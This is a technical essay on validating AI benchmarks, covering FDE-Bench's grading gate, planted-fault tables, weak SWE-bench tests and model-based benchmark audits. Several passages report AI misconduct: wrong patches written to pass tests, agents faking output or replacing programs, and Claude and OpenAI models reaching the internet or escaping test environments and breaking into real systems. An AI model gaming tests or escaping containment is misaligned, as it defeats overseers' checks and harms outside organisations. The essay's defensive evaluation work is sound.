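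A stricter project can refuse any proposal that changes both a task and the gate, since changes to the gate need a different test anyway. Before adopting a new version of the gate, the maintainers should run it to confirm that it still accepts every previously accepted task and rejects a set of planted faults.

### FDE-Bench, a gate in use

*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark whose gate follows several of these rules. The benchmark tests whether AI agents can turn application code into a running system. An agent receives a written request, a specification of what the customer must be able to observe, and a folder with the application and its incomplete or broken configuration. The agent then submits configuration files for Docker, Docker Compose or Kubernetes, which package and run software.

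The grader discards the system the agent had running, rebuilds it from the submitted files and runs hidden checks in four layers. The files must build, the services must start and stay ready, the system must behave as specified, and it must meet constraints such as a ban on plaintext passwords. Each layer is worth 0.25 points, but the agent resolves the task only if it passes all four.

Before releasing a task, the team runs four prepared submissions through the grader:

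| Submission | Required result | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Resolves the task | Nobody can solve the task, or the checks reject correct work |
| The starting folder, unchanged | Fails | The task is already solved |
| A mechanical transcription of the specification | Fails | The specification gives away the answers |
| A generic stub that only listens on the right port | Fails | The checks only confirm that something responds |

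Three of the four submissions have to fail, so a crash could easily be mistaken for an expected failure. Ding and colleagues therefore count an error in any of the four as a gate error, never as a pass.

An early audit found that 58 of the 61 constants in the hidden checks appeared word for word in the specifications. A program that copied the specification without reading the application solved the pilot tasks, so the team discarded the pilot results. The team then rewrote the visible files to describe only what a customer could observe, and made the transcription and the stub permanent parts of the gate. Another audit found that an early set-up gave the agent's processes access to the Docker connection that controlled the grader. None of the four submissions tries to reach the grader, so the team added separate tests of the isolation.

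A reference solution can pass even if the checks accept only that one way of solving the task. Each task therefore has a second solution, built differently, that must also pass. The version 1.0 records contain successful runs of the second solution for 132 of the 136 tasks.

In the published results, the reference solutions resolved all 136 tasks and the three trivial submissions resolved none. The gate guarantees both figures because it rejects any task with a different outcome, so they are not independent evidence of quality. The trivial submissions' partial scores are more informative. The stub averaged 0.44, the transcription 0.34 and the unchanged folder 0.22. On the 70 repair tasks, where part of the configuration already works, the unchanged folder averaged 0.42, compared with 0.004 on the 66 tasks that start without a working configuration. A model that averaged 0.5 on the repair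 tasks would therefore have done little better than the unchanged folder.

The seven models the team tested resolved between 52.9% and 75.0% of the tasks, with Gemini-3.6-Flash in first place. The team had aimed for a best score of 35% to 60%, so they could report that the benchmark was easier than planned. All seven models failed the same ten tasks, and the team needed the reference solutions to tell whether those tasks were difficult or broken.

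The team also tried three attacks on 135 of the tasks, and none resolved a task. One of them, a health probe that tests nothing, passed the readiness layer, and only the later layers stopped it. The team designed these attacks itself, so an outsider might find others.

### Defects that FDE-Bench's gate missed

Three tasks stopped working even though the project had a gate. When the team packaged the benchmark on 28 July 2026, one reference solution lost the flag that kept its web server running and no longer resolved its task. In two other tasks, the checks crashed because a variable had the same name as a built-in method of Python's threads. Claude Opus 5 had resolved both tasks in late July trials, so the fault either was introduced later or affected only some runs. The team left all three tasks out of the version 1.0 results and restored them in version 1.1. Running the gate on the packaged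 files that users receive should catch a lost flag like this one.

The specifications also omitted some requirements. Version 1.0 listed 63 graded behaviours, across 57 tasks, that no specification mentioned. In 29 cases, the system had to stay up and healthy for a fixed time. A reference solution is unlikely to expose such a gap if its author knows what the hidden checks require. Version 1.1 closed 56 of the gaps. The remaining seven affect four tasks, and no model's score depended on them.

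These corrections affected 64 tasks, and the team ran the gate again on all of them. The specification had changed in 29, and the other 35 were Kubernetes tasks that share a corrected rule for finding the service to test. On every task, both solutions passed and the trivial submissions and attacks failed. A correction to shared code can break any task that uses it, so a gate that checks only edited task files would have missed the 35. The team reran the models on only the 32 tasks with new specifications or repairs, so the models' scores on the other Kubernetes tasks still come from the old rule.

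The results include one task with a known defect. Its instructions described building and deploying the system but didn't mention that the grader would also fetch the finished image from a registry. Claude-Sonnet-5 failed at that stage, as did Claude Opus 5 in a separate trial, while the other six models got past it. The team kept the task because they exclude a task only if it can't give a valid result for any model. Removing it would have changed each model's score by less than one percentage point, but it would have broken a tie between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's favor. A fixed rule for exclusions keeps a team from settling such a tie by choosing which task to drop.

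Two of the gate's runs failed when the machine was short of memory and passed later on an idle one. The team concluded that checks involving time limits need a dedicated machine. They also acknowledge that passing the gate once doesn't show that a task's grading is stable.

### AgentKernelArena and Inspect Evals

AgentKernelArena, AMD's benchmark for optimising GPU programs, relies more on a language model's judgement. A coding agent, either Claude Code or Codex, runs AMD's ten checks in this order:

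1. The required fields exist and have the right types.
2. The source files exist.
3. The functions to optimise exist in those files.
4. The code compiles.
5. The correctness test runs successfully.
6. The speed test does too, if the task has one.
7. The correctness test is meaningful and doesn't pass trivially.
8. The task needs no undeclared outside files.
9. No command hangs.
10. The output fits the standard result format.

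AgentKernelArena's validator returns "pass", "warn" or "fail", and only a failure blocks the merge outright. AMD's example of a warning is a questionable correctness test, which is a serious fault because a test that accepts wrong code makes every score meaningless. FDE-Bench blocks a comparable fault because its gate runs a worthless submission to check whether it is accepted. AgentKernelArena's validator reads the test and judges it, which is a weaker basis for blocking a change. A project could get a firmer answer by submitting a deliberately wrong GPU program and requiring the test to reject it.

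If a task carries a skip mark or requires a different GPU, the program removes it before validation and leaves it out of the summary. A summary without failures may therefore cover fewer tasks than were requested. Time limits can also leave a validation unfinished. AMD's sample settings allow 20 minutes for a whole task but 10 minutes each for compiling, testing correctness and measuring speed, so a task can run out of time even if each step stays within its own limit. A gate that uses the validator should treat a missing report as a failure.

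AgentKernelArena also supplies some of the measuring code instead of leaving it to the task author. For many tasks, the committed files contain only a placeholder for the timing code, and the framework inserts the real code from a central folder at each run. AMD's *Add a task in AgentKernelArena* (2026) tells authors not to edit the placeholders by hand.

Inspect Evals divides authority between automatic checks, a language model (Claude) and people. On its register, maintainers can waive Claude's objections with a comment, although security findings need a separate command. They cannot waive a failed automatic check. A contributor who thinks Claude is wrong can appeal to the maintainers. If Claude finds an existing evaluation with a similar name, Inspect Evals treats this as a warning, which the contributor can answer in a comment.

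Claude also reviews edits to an entry's title or description, but not changes to its published results. Only the automatic checks and the human reviewer can therefore keep a wrong score out of the register.

Inspect Evals uses a language model for a first review of fixes to evaluations in its library, and a person makes the decision. Contributors may use AI to write code, but they must review and test it themselves before submitting it. A proposal opened by an AI agent must stay a draft until the agent's user has reviewed it.

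Adding a new evaluation used to take much more work. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Checklist* calls for a quality summary, a report on whether the test measures what its name implies, and an analysis of each model's transcripts, which contributors can limit to a random 100 samples. A maintainer then read the code. Under the register, Inspect Evals uses most quality tests to inform users rather than to block submissions.

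This is a reasonable choice for a catalogue of other people's evaluations, because its users can read the quality information and decide for themselves. It is harder to justify for a project that publishes scores under its own name, because most readers of a leaderboard never look at the evaluation behind it.

### Eight faults in the science task

The table below is constructed. It plants one fault at a time in the science task and shows the result of every check, even where an earlier failure would have stopped the change. The eight faults are:

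- **Misspelled key:** an extra line reads `num_fewshots: 0`.
- **Literal `'\n'`:** the stop sequence is a backslash followed by an n.
- **Test demonstrations:** the file contains `fewshot_split: test`.
- **Shifted index:** a conversion from positions to letters is off by one, so every gold letter is wrong but still valid.
- **Unshuffled options:** the correct option always comes first.
- **Over-strict filter:** the pattern `'^([ABCD])$'` accepts a letter only if the response contains nothing else.
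- **Wrong keys:** 30 gold letters have been wrong since the dataset's original release.
- **Easy data:** a contributor has deleted the 300 hardest questions.

| Fault | File rules | Data and rendering | Demonstration overlap | Old and new version | Random answers | Constant answers | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled key | Blocks | Error | Error | Error | Error | Error | Error |
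| Literal `'\n'` | Blocks | Passes | Passes | Reports | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Test demonstrations | Blocks | Passes | Blocks | Reports | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Shifted index | Passes | Passes | Passes | Reports | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
| Unshuffled options | Passes | Passes | Passes | Reports | Passes | Blocks | Passes |
| Over-strict filter | Passes | Passes | Passes | Reports | Passes | Passes | Blocks |
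| Wrong keys | Passes | Passes | Passes | No change | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Easy data | Passes | Blocks | Passes | Reports | Passes | Passes | Passes |

"Reports" means that the comparison blocks the change until the author raises the task version. After that, only a reviewer's objection can stop the change. A new task has no old version to compare against, so this column would not protect it.

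The misspelled key causes an error in every later check because the harness can't build a task with an unknown field. If the gate counted errors as passes, only the file rules would reject the key.

The literal `'\n'` passes the gold-answer check even if the prepared response continues with an invented question, because the science task's filter takes the first letter it finds. Only the rule against backslashes blocks it.

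The prepared answers don't depend on the prompt, so taking demonstrations from the test split doesn't affect them. Scanning each finished prompt for a second copy of its own question would find nothing, because with these settings the harness excludes the current question from the demonstrations. The overlap check blocks the change because it compares where the two sets of rows come from. If the contributor had instead pointed the train split at the test file, the change would have passed the file rules, and only the overlap check would have blocked it.

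The random-answer check doesn't block any of the eight faults, but it would detect a filter that ignores D or an index that points past the last option. It uses so few resources that it is still worth running.

The shifted index passes the constant-answer check because it only rearranges the letters' shares of correct answers. A is now correct for 24% of questions, B for 26%, C for 28% and D for 22%, all below the 29% limit. A gate that required the old shares would reject the shifted index, but it would also block almost every legitimate correction to the answer key. The gold answers score 0% because they come from a separate key.

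If the options aren't shuffled, the correct answer is always first, so the same key gives A for every question and the scorer correctly accepts it. The gold answers therefore score 100% on a test that a model could pass by always answering A.

The over-strict filter accepts every bare letter, so random and constant answers get their expected scores, and bare gold letters would score 100%. The gate blocks the change only because it also submits gold answers in sentences such as "The answer is C.", which score 0%.

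The 30 wrong keys pass every check because the separate key comes from the same original release and contains the same mistakes. If the contributor had introduced these mistakes, the comparison would list 30 changed answers and the gold answers would score 97%.

Deleting the 300 hardest questions fails only the row-count check, which the contributor can't edit. If the contributor had replaced those questions with easy ones, the count would still be 1,000. Only the comparison would show the change, because random, constant and gold answers score the same on easy questions as on hard ones.

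## Faults that pass every check

Prepared answers test a scorer on only a few inputs. On the science task, they cover most of what a model could submit, because every answer amounts to one of four letters. But on a coding task, a model can submit any program, including plausible wrong ones and correct ones that look nothing like the reference solution.

Suppose a task asks for a Python function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The tests import a function named `is_leap_year` and try it on 2000, 2023 and 2024, but the instructions don't mention that name.

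| Submission | Is it correct? | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The reference solution | Yes | Yes |
| An empty file | No | No |
| `is_leap_year`, which always answers "yes" | No | No |
| `is_leap_year`, which only checks whether 4 divides the year | No | Yes |
| A correct function named `leap` | Yes | No |

A gate that ran the first three submissions would accept the task. The fourth submission wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year but passes because no test tries such a year. The fifth fails because the tests can't find it. Audits of published benchmarks have found many examples of both faults.

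### Wrong answers that pass

In SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a bug report and the project's code, but not the tests used to grade its patch. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) tried to get wrong patches to pass those tests.

Rajan asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for patches that would pass a task's tests but make the program behave incorrectly, and ran each one through the official harness. Two further rounds used the logs of failed attempts to improve the patches. After dropping one task whose reference patch didn't work, Rajan had results for 49 tasks. A wrong patch passed on nine of them in the first round and on five more in the later rounds, 14 tasks (29%) in total. The whole attack cost $6.04 in model fees.

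The 29% is a rough figure. The 14 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, Django and Astropy, so the rate may differ in the other ten. The paper also doesn't describe a separate check that the accepted patches are wrong, and a patch that Claude meant to be wrong could be correct by accident. On the other hand, a stronger model with more attempts would probably get past more of the tests.

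Weak tests may also raise published scores. Rajan compared 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified and found that they did better on the 14 weak tasks than on the other 35. Adjusted for human reviewers' difficulty ratings, the gap was 14.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.8 to 16.5). That interval is too narrow because it treats the submissions as independent, although they all attempted the same 49 tasks. If the share of submissions that solve a task has a standard deviation of 35 points across tasks, the standard error of the gap is 35 × √(1/14 + 1/35), or about 11 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

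Agents that control a whole machine have more ways to pass without solving the task. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (Bercovich, 2026) cites an audit that found working exploits for more than 15% of the tasks in five public benchmarks for such agents. Some exploits only faked the expected output, while others replaced programs on the machine.

A project can add this kind of attack to its gate by asking a model for several wrong solutions to each task, running them, and having a person read any that pass. At Rajan's prices, this costs about 12 cents per task.

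### Correct answers that fail

The opposite fault is the subject of OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 82 problems, or 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
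| The tests demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests for a Pylint task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions |
| The tests demand behaviour that the description omits | 18.8% | A SymPy fix resolved three bug reports and the tests cover all three, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 tended to fail. Even if the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would still make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would then score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

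Running the reference patches can't reveal these flaws. Each reference patch comes from the same change to the project as its tests, so it already uses the right function name and fixes all three bugs. A second solution is a better test if its author has seen only the instructions, though FDE-Bench's gate included a second solution and still missed some unstated requirements.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken too. Some reject correct solutions, and others test so little that an incomplete fix passes.

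### Mistakes shared by the instructions, solution and tests

One person often writes a task's instructions, reference solution and tests, so a single misunderstanding can affect all three. Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks, has some clear examples. In version 2.0, the task `regex-log` requires a search pattern that recognises IP addresses, among other things, and rejects numbers with leading zeros. The reference solution accepts some of these numbers, such as 01, and no test includes one. An agent that does nothing fails this task and the reference solution passes, so both baselines give the results a gate would require.

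The tests for the task `install-windows-3.11` make a hidden assumption. The instructions ask for a virtual machine that accepts keyboard input from a program, which an agent can arrange in many ways, but the tests connect through one file, `/tmp/qemu-monitor.sock`. According to Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, the reference solution uses that file, but the instructions don't mention it.

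Bercovich submitted this task and later wrote a guideline warning against this mistake. As a reviewer for Terminal-Bench, Bercovich is suspicious of reference solutions that go straight to the answer. A fair solution first runs the commands that reveal the problem, because an agent would have to do the same.

Such defects were common in version 2.0, where Buchanan, Linderman and Re (*Benchmarks as Software*) found faults in 28 of 89 tasks, including overly prescriptive instructions, tests that check too little, and outside software that had changed since the release. They published the repaired tasks as version 2.1. On that version, scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the agents' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

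Version 3.0 has a longer review. According to Terminal-Bench, each task goes through static checks, is reviewed by a language model and by people, and is attempted by leading agents and by an agent that tries to cheat. The reference solution is also run. The cheating agent tries some of the possible submissions between the reference solution and an empty one. The tests run in a separate container, which makes them harder to tamper with and lets the team regrade old submissions when it corrects a test. But if the task's author has misunderstood the subject, the tests will still enforce that misunderstanding.

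A factual error can pass even a comparison with a separate answer key. MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, shows an Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building the painting was made for. The gold answer is "royal palace", but Wang and colleagues point out that he made it for a convent in Florence. All three versions of the question have the same wrong answer, so comparing them would appear to confirm it, as a circular gold-answer check would.

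### Valid settings that favour one model

Some choices in a specification suit one model better than another without being wrong. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues changed only the agent program, the software through which a model runs commands, and kept the same OpenAI model. Moving from Codex to Terminus 2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the lower score came from running out of time. A specification with either program and either budget would pass every check.

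Developers have also scored their models on different parts of the same benchmark. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI used 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers typically leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their own machines, which is a fair reason, but the omissions can be enough to change the order of two leading models. A model that solves 375 of 477 tasks scores 78.6%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 75.0% to 79.6%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23.

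The risk is greater when somebody chooses the settings after seeing the scores. Suppose two models are equally good on average, but the gap between them varies with a standard deviation of 2 points from one valid setting to the next. If somebody tries ten settings and publishes the one that most favours the first model, that model will lead by about 3 points on average. The published file looks like any other, and the nine discarded ones never reach the gate. Parupudi's experiment, in which four models each came first under at least one reasonable set-up, suggests that a determined author would often find a setting that favours their preferred model.

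Evaluators face a similar choice when they remove broken tasks. Wang and colleagues recalculated the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard without the tasks that their auditing program had flagged. When they removed every flagged task, one system rose eight places and another fell eight. When they removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by no more than two places. Wang and colleagues warn that people could exclude flagged tasks selectively to inflate a score.

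A project can prevent most of this by merging the settings, including the rule for exclusions, before anyone runs the models it wants to compare. If it has already tried several settings, it should publish the results for all of them.

### Test questions in the training data

A model may have learned the answers during training. No check on a task file can detect this, because the file is the same whether or not the model was trained on its contents.

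OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a note that Django might have added a parameter with this name around version 4.1, which was correct.

To look for memorised tasks more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models, GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, over 15 turns for each task. All three reproduced specific details of some tasks. Gemini produced the content of the bug report and the exact fix for one Django task from its identifier alone. GPT-5 had the reference patch and could have revealed the answer in its questions, so a judge model checked the strongest cases for this and people reviewed the published examples.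 OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks each model had memorised, so its audit doesn't show how much memorisation raised their scores.

Memorisation distorts scores most when the tests are too strict. A model that has memorised the name `edit_only` passes, but one that solves the problem as described fails if it uses a different name. On such a task, a higher score may only mean that the model's training data included more of Django's history.

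A project can reduce the risk of models training on its questions by keeping some of them private or putting its data behind a password. It can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the dataset and exclude it from training. The string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't protect questions copied from a public source, such as those in SWE-bench.

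### Tests of the wrong ability

A task can have correct answers, fair tests and clear instructions and still measure something other than what its name implies. In one of Bercovich's examples, an agent fails because it writes an amount of money with a dollar sign where the tests require a plain number. If the instructions specified a plain number, the failure is genuine. But a task with many such rules mostly measures how carefully an agent follows a format, even if its author meant it to test accounting.

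Time limits can also make a task measure something other than what was intended. In the comparison of Codex and Terminus 2, the tasks were meant to test whether a model could solve a problem, but part of the difference in scores was due only to how quickly the agent program worked.

A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question itself. Suppose the wrong options in the science task are often absurd, so that a reader can guess the right one from general knowledge. Random and constant answers would still get their expected scores, since they don't depend on the wording. A project can test for this fault by giving a model the four options without the question. A score well above 25% means that the options give away some of the answers, or that the model has memorised the test.

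For agent tasks, failed attempts are the best evidence of whether the task is at fault. Bercovich suggests running a capable model on the task five times and comparing the failures. If the agents all misread the same sentence, the task needs clearer instructions. If they understood the goal but chose a poor approach, the task is probably measuring what it should.

### Declared settings and the real environment

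A checker can confirm that a file or prompt describes an environment without internet access, but it can't verify from the text that the real machine is offline. A mismatch between the description and the machine led to three break-ins in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in each case, a Claude model reached the internet during a test and then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

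A fourth case came to light in September. Anthropic explained then that Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in the first three cases the misconfiguration was in an evaluation environment run by a third party. Anthropic could therefore have checked every line of its own instructions without finding the fault.

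The most direct way to check that the network is closed is to start the real environment and try to reach an outside address from where the agent will run. If the connection succeeds, the evaluation should not start. If it fails, the network may be closed or the probe may be broken, so the probe should first contact an internal service that is supposed to be available. The probe should run before every evaluation, because somebody may change the network after the gate has accepted the task.

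An agent may get out of even a closed network. Nine days before Anthropic's first report, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. A project that tests dangerous skills should also monitor network connections while the agent is working.

Other declared settings need the same check. A short script can measure the memory and processor time the agent actually gets, and confirm that the agent can't open the folder with the hidden tests.

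### Audits by language models

Finding faults in instructions, answers and tests takes time and expert knowledge, so several teams have tried using language models as auditors. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchGuard, which puts a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment files into a single prompt. The model checks them for contradictions in a fixed order. For each one, it must cite the relevant lines and estimate how severe the fault is and how likely it is to be real. Ordinary code runs a few additional fixed checks.

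BenchGuard was first tried on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the faults it found. In one task, the instructions name the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads a different one. In another, the instructions specify molecules in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the scoring script checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Experts had missed both faults in several rounds of review.

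BIXBench, a test of data analysis in biology, allowed a fairer measurement because experts had already independently reviewed 50 of its tasks and corrected 24 separate issues. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 of them exactly. Five models together found 20, or 83.3%, in less than 12 minutes for $14.38.

Of the 383 findings from the five models, 272 didn't even partly match any of the experts' corrections. Tu and colleagues sorted these and found that most were general complaints about scoring, disputes over defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent would have anyway. Only 24 pointed to a concrete contradiction, and they concerned just five tasks. In one, the question is about jackdaws but the expected answer seems to describe a different bird. In another, the scoring script removes a minus sign. Sorting the 272 findings took less than an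 hour, which is reasonable for finding five possible faults that the experts had missed.

In Auto Benchmark Audit, built by Wang and colleagues, one agent first collects a benchmark's files and arranges them in a standard form. A second agent then examines each task with command-line tools, and can also read records of earlier attempts by other agents. To rate severity, the auditor judges whether most of five hypothetical competent developers, given the instructions, would produce something that the tests accept.

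With Claude Opus 4.7, the program reported suspected major faults in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. People reviewed 56 of these findings and judged 73% to be right, or 91% including those that were partly right. One partly right finding concerned a task that asks for three researchers with a particular profile. The scoring script checks only two of the three names, both of which are very common Chinese names. The 56 findings came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, so the error rate on the other 156 could be different.

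In two comparisons, the auditor missed faults that people had found. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench had independently proposed repairs for 21 issues, and the auditor, which had access to recorded attempts, found 14 of them. Without recorded attempts, it flagged only 57 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 21 of them for major faults. OpenAI's engineers found 82 flawed problems in their sample of 138, so the auditor missed at least 25 of those, even if all 57 tasks it flagged were among the 82.

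Wang and colleagues also ran their auditor with Claude Opus 4.6, which allows a direct comparison with BenchGuard:

| | BenchGuard | Auto Benchmark Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Method | One prompt with all the files | An agent that inspects the files |
| BIXBench issues found with Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| ScienceAgentBench faults found with Opus 4.6 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Cost per task | $0.12 with Opus 4.6, $0.29 with five models | About $0.60 with Opus 4.7 |

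A difference of two issues is too small to show that one method is better. For a project with a limited budget, running the cheaper program with several models looks like the better first step, since combining five models found seven more issues than the best single model.

An audit could also find the 30 gold letters that have been wrong since the science task's original release, because a language model can work out the answers without the key. At the $0.40 or so per question that Wang and colleagues paid for MMMU-Pro, auditing all 1,000 questions would cost about $400. A person should confirm each suspected error before changing the key, since the auditor may be wrong.

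### Does an auditor share the author's blind spots?

An auditor that resembles a task's author may overlook the same mistakes. Rajan's attempt to repair weak tests comes closest to measuring this. A language model wrote extra tests to catch the wrong patches, and a language-model judge decided whether each test would work. Rajan names Claude Sonnet 4 as the model for the whole study, so the same model apparently wrote and judged the tests.

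The judge marked 10 of 11 tasks as repaired. Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. One worked, one couldn't run because of how its file was organised, and six failed on the reference patch, which should pass. One of the six checked that Django's `escape()` turns HTML codes into ordinary characters, although it does the opposite. The judge had reasoned from the same false premise and approved the test.

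Rajan then added a step that ran every new test on the reference patch before the judge considered it. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed, which is the 61.9% that Gupta and Joshi's survey cites. With this step and further attempts, nine of the 11 tasks counted as repaired. Even then, only the judge's opinion supported the claim that the new tests would stop the wrong patches. Running the tests on those patches would have settled the question with little extra work.

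This experiment doesn't show that similarity was the problem. Predicting what code will do without running it is hard for any reader, and a judge from another company might have approved the same tests.

BenchGuard's results give a rough idea of how much different models' blind spots overlap. On BIXBench, the five models missed 11, 12, 13, 15 and 16 of the 24 issues. If their misses were independent, the expected number that all five miss would be

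24 × (11/24) × (12/24) × (13/24) × (15/24) × (16/24) ≈ 1.2

All five models missed the same four issues, although at least one model came close on three of them. Some overlap is expected because some issues are harder for every model, and 24 issues are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the result fits Gupta and Joshi's point that graders tend to make the same mistakes.

GPT-5.4 reported seven times that BIXBench's language-model judge was biased towards one way of solving a problem, and the other four models never reported this. Tu and colleagues don't settle whether the other models missed a real bias or GPT-5.4 raised seven false alarms.

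Human and model reviewers each seem to catch faults that the other misses. In one BIXBench task, the reference solution drops two samples that the instructions never mention. All five models noticed this, but the expert reviewers had not flagged it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which investigator agents and engineers then reviewed. The agents, with a researcher making the final call, classed 200 as broken, but the engineers classed 249. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, the audit didn't measure how many broken tasks the filter missed.

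Automated checks can miss serious problems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's automated search of 141,000 transcripts for break-ins missed a fourth incident. Anthropic later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others.

None of these studies measured shared blind spots directly, which would require varying who wrote the tasks and who audited them. Two model families could each write 100 tasks and then audit all 200, with experts deciding which faults are real. If each family found fewer faults in its own tasks than the other family did, shared blind spots would be the likely reason.

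Until somebody runs that experiment, a project can rely less on the auditor's judgement by turning each finding into a submission. If the auditor reports that the tests would reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one, it should write that solution. Running the submission shows whether the tests behave as the auditor predicted. A person then only has to decide whether the submission is correct, and confirmed submissions can join the prepared answers that the gate runs on every later change.
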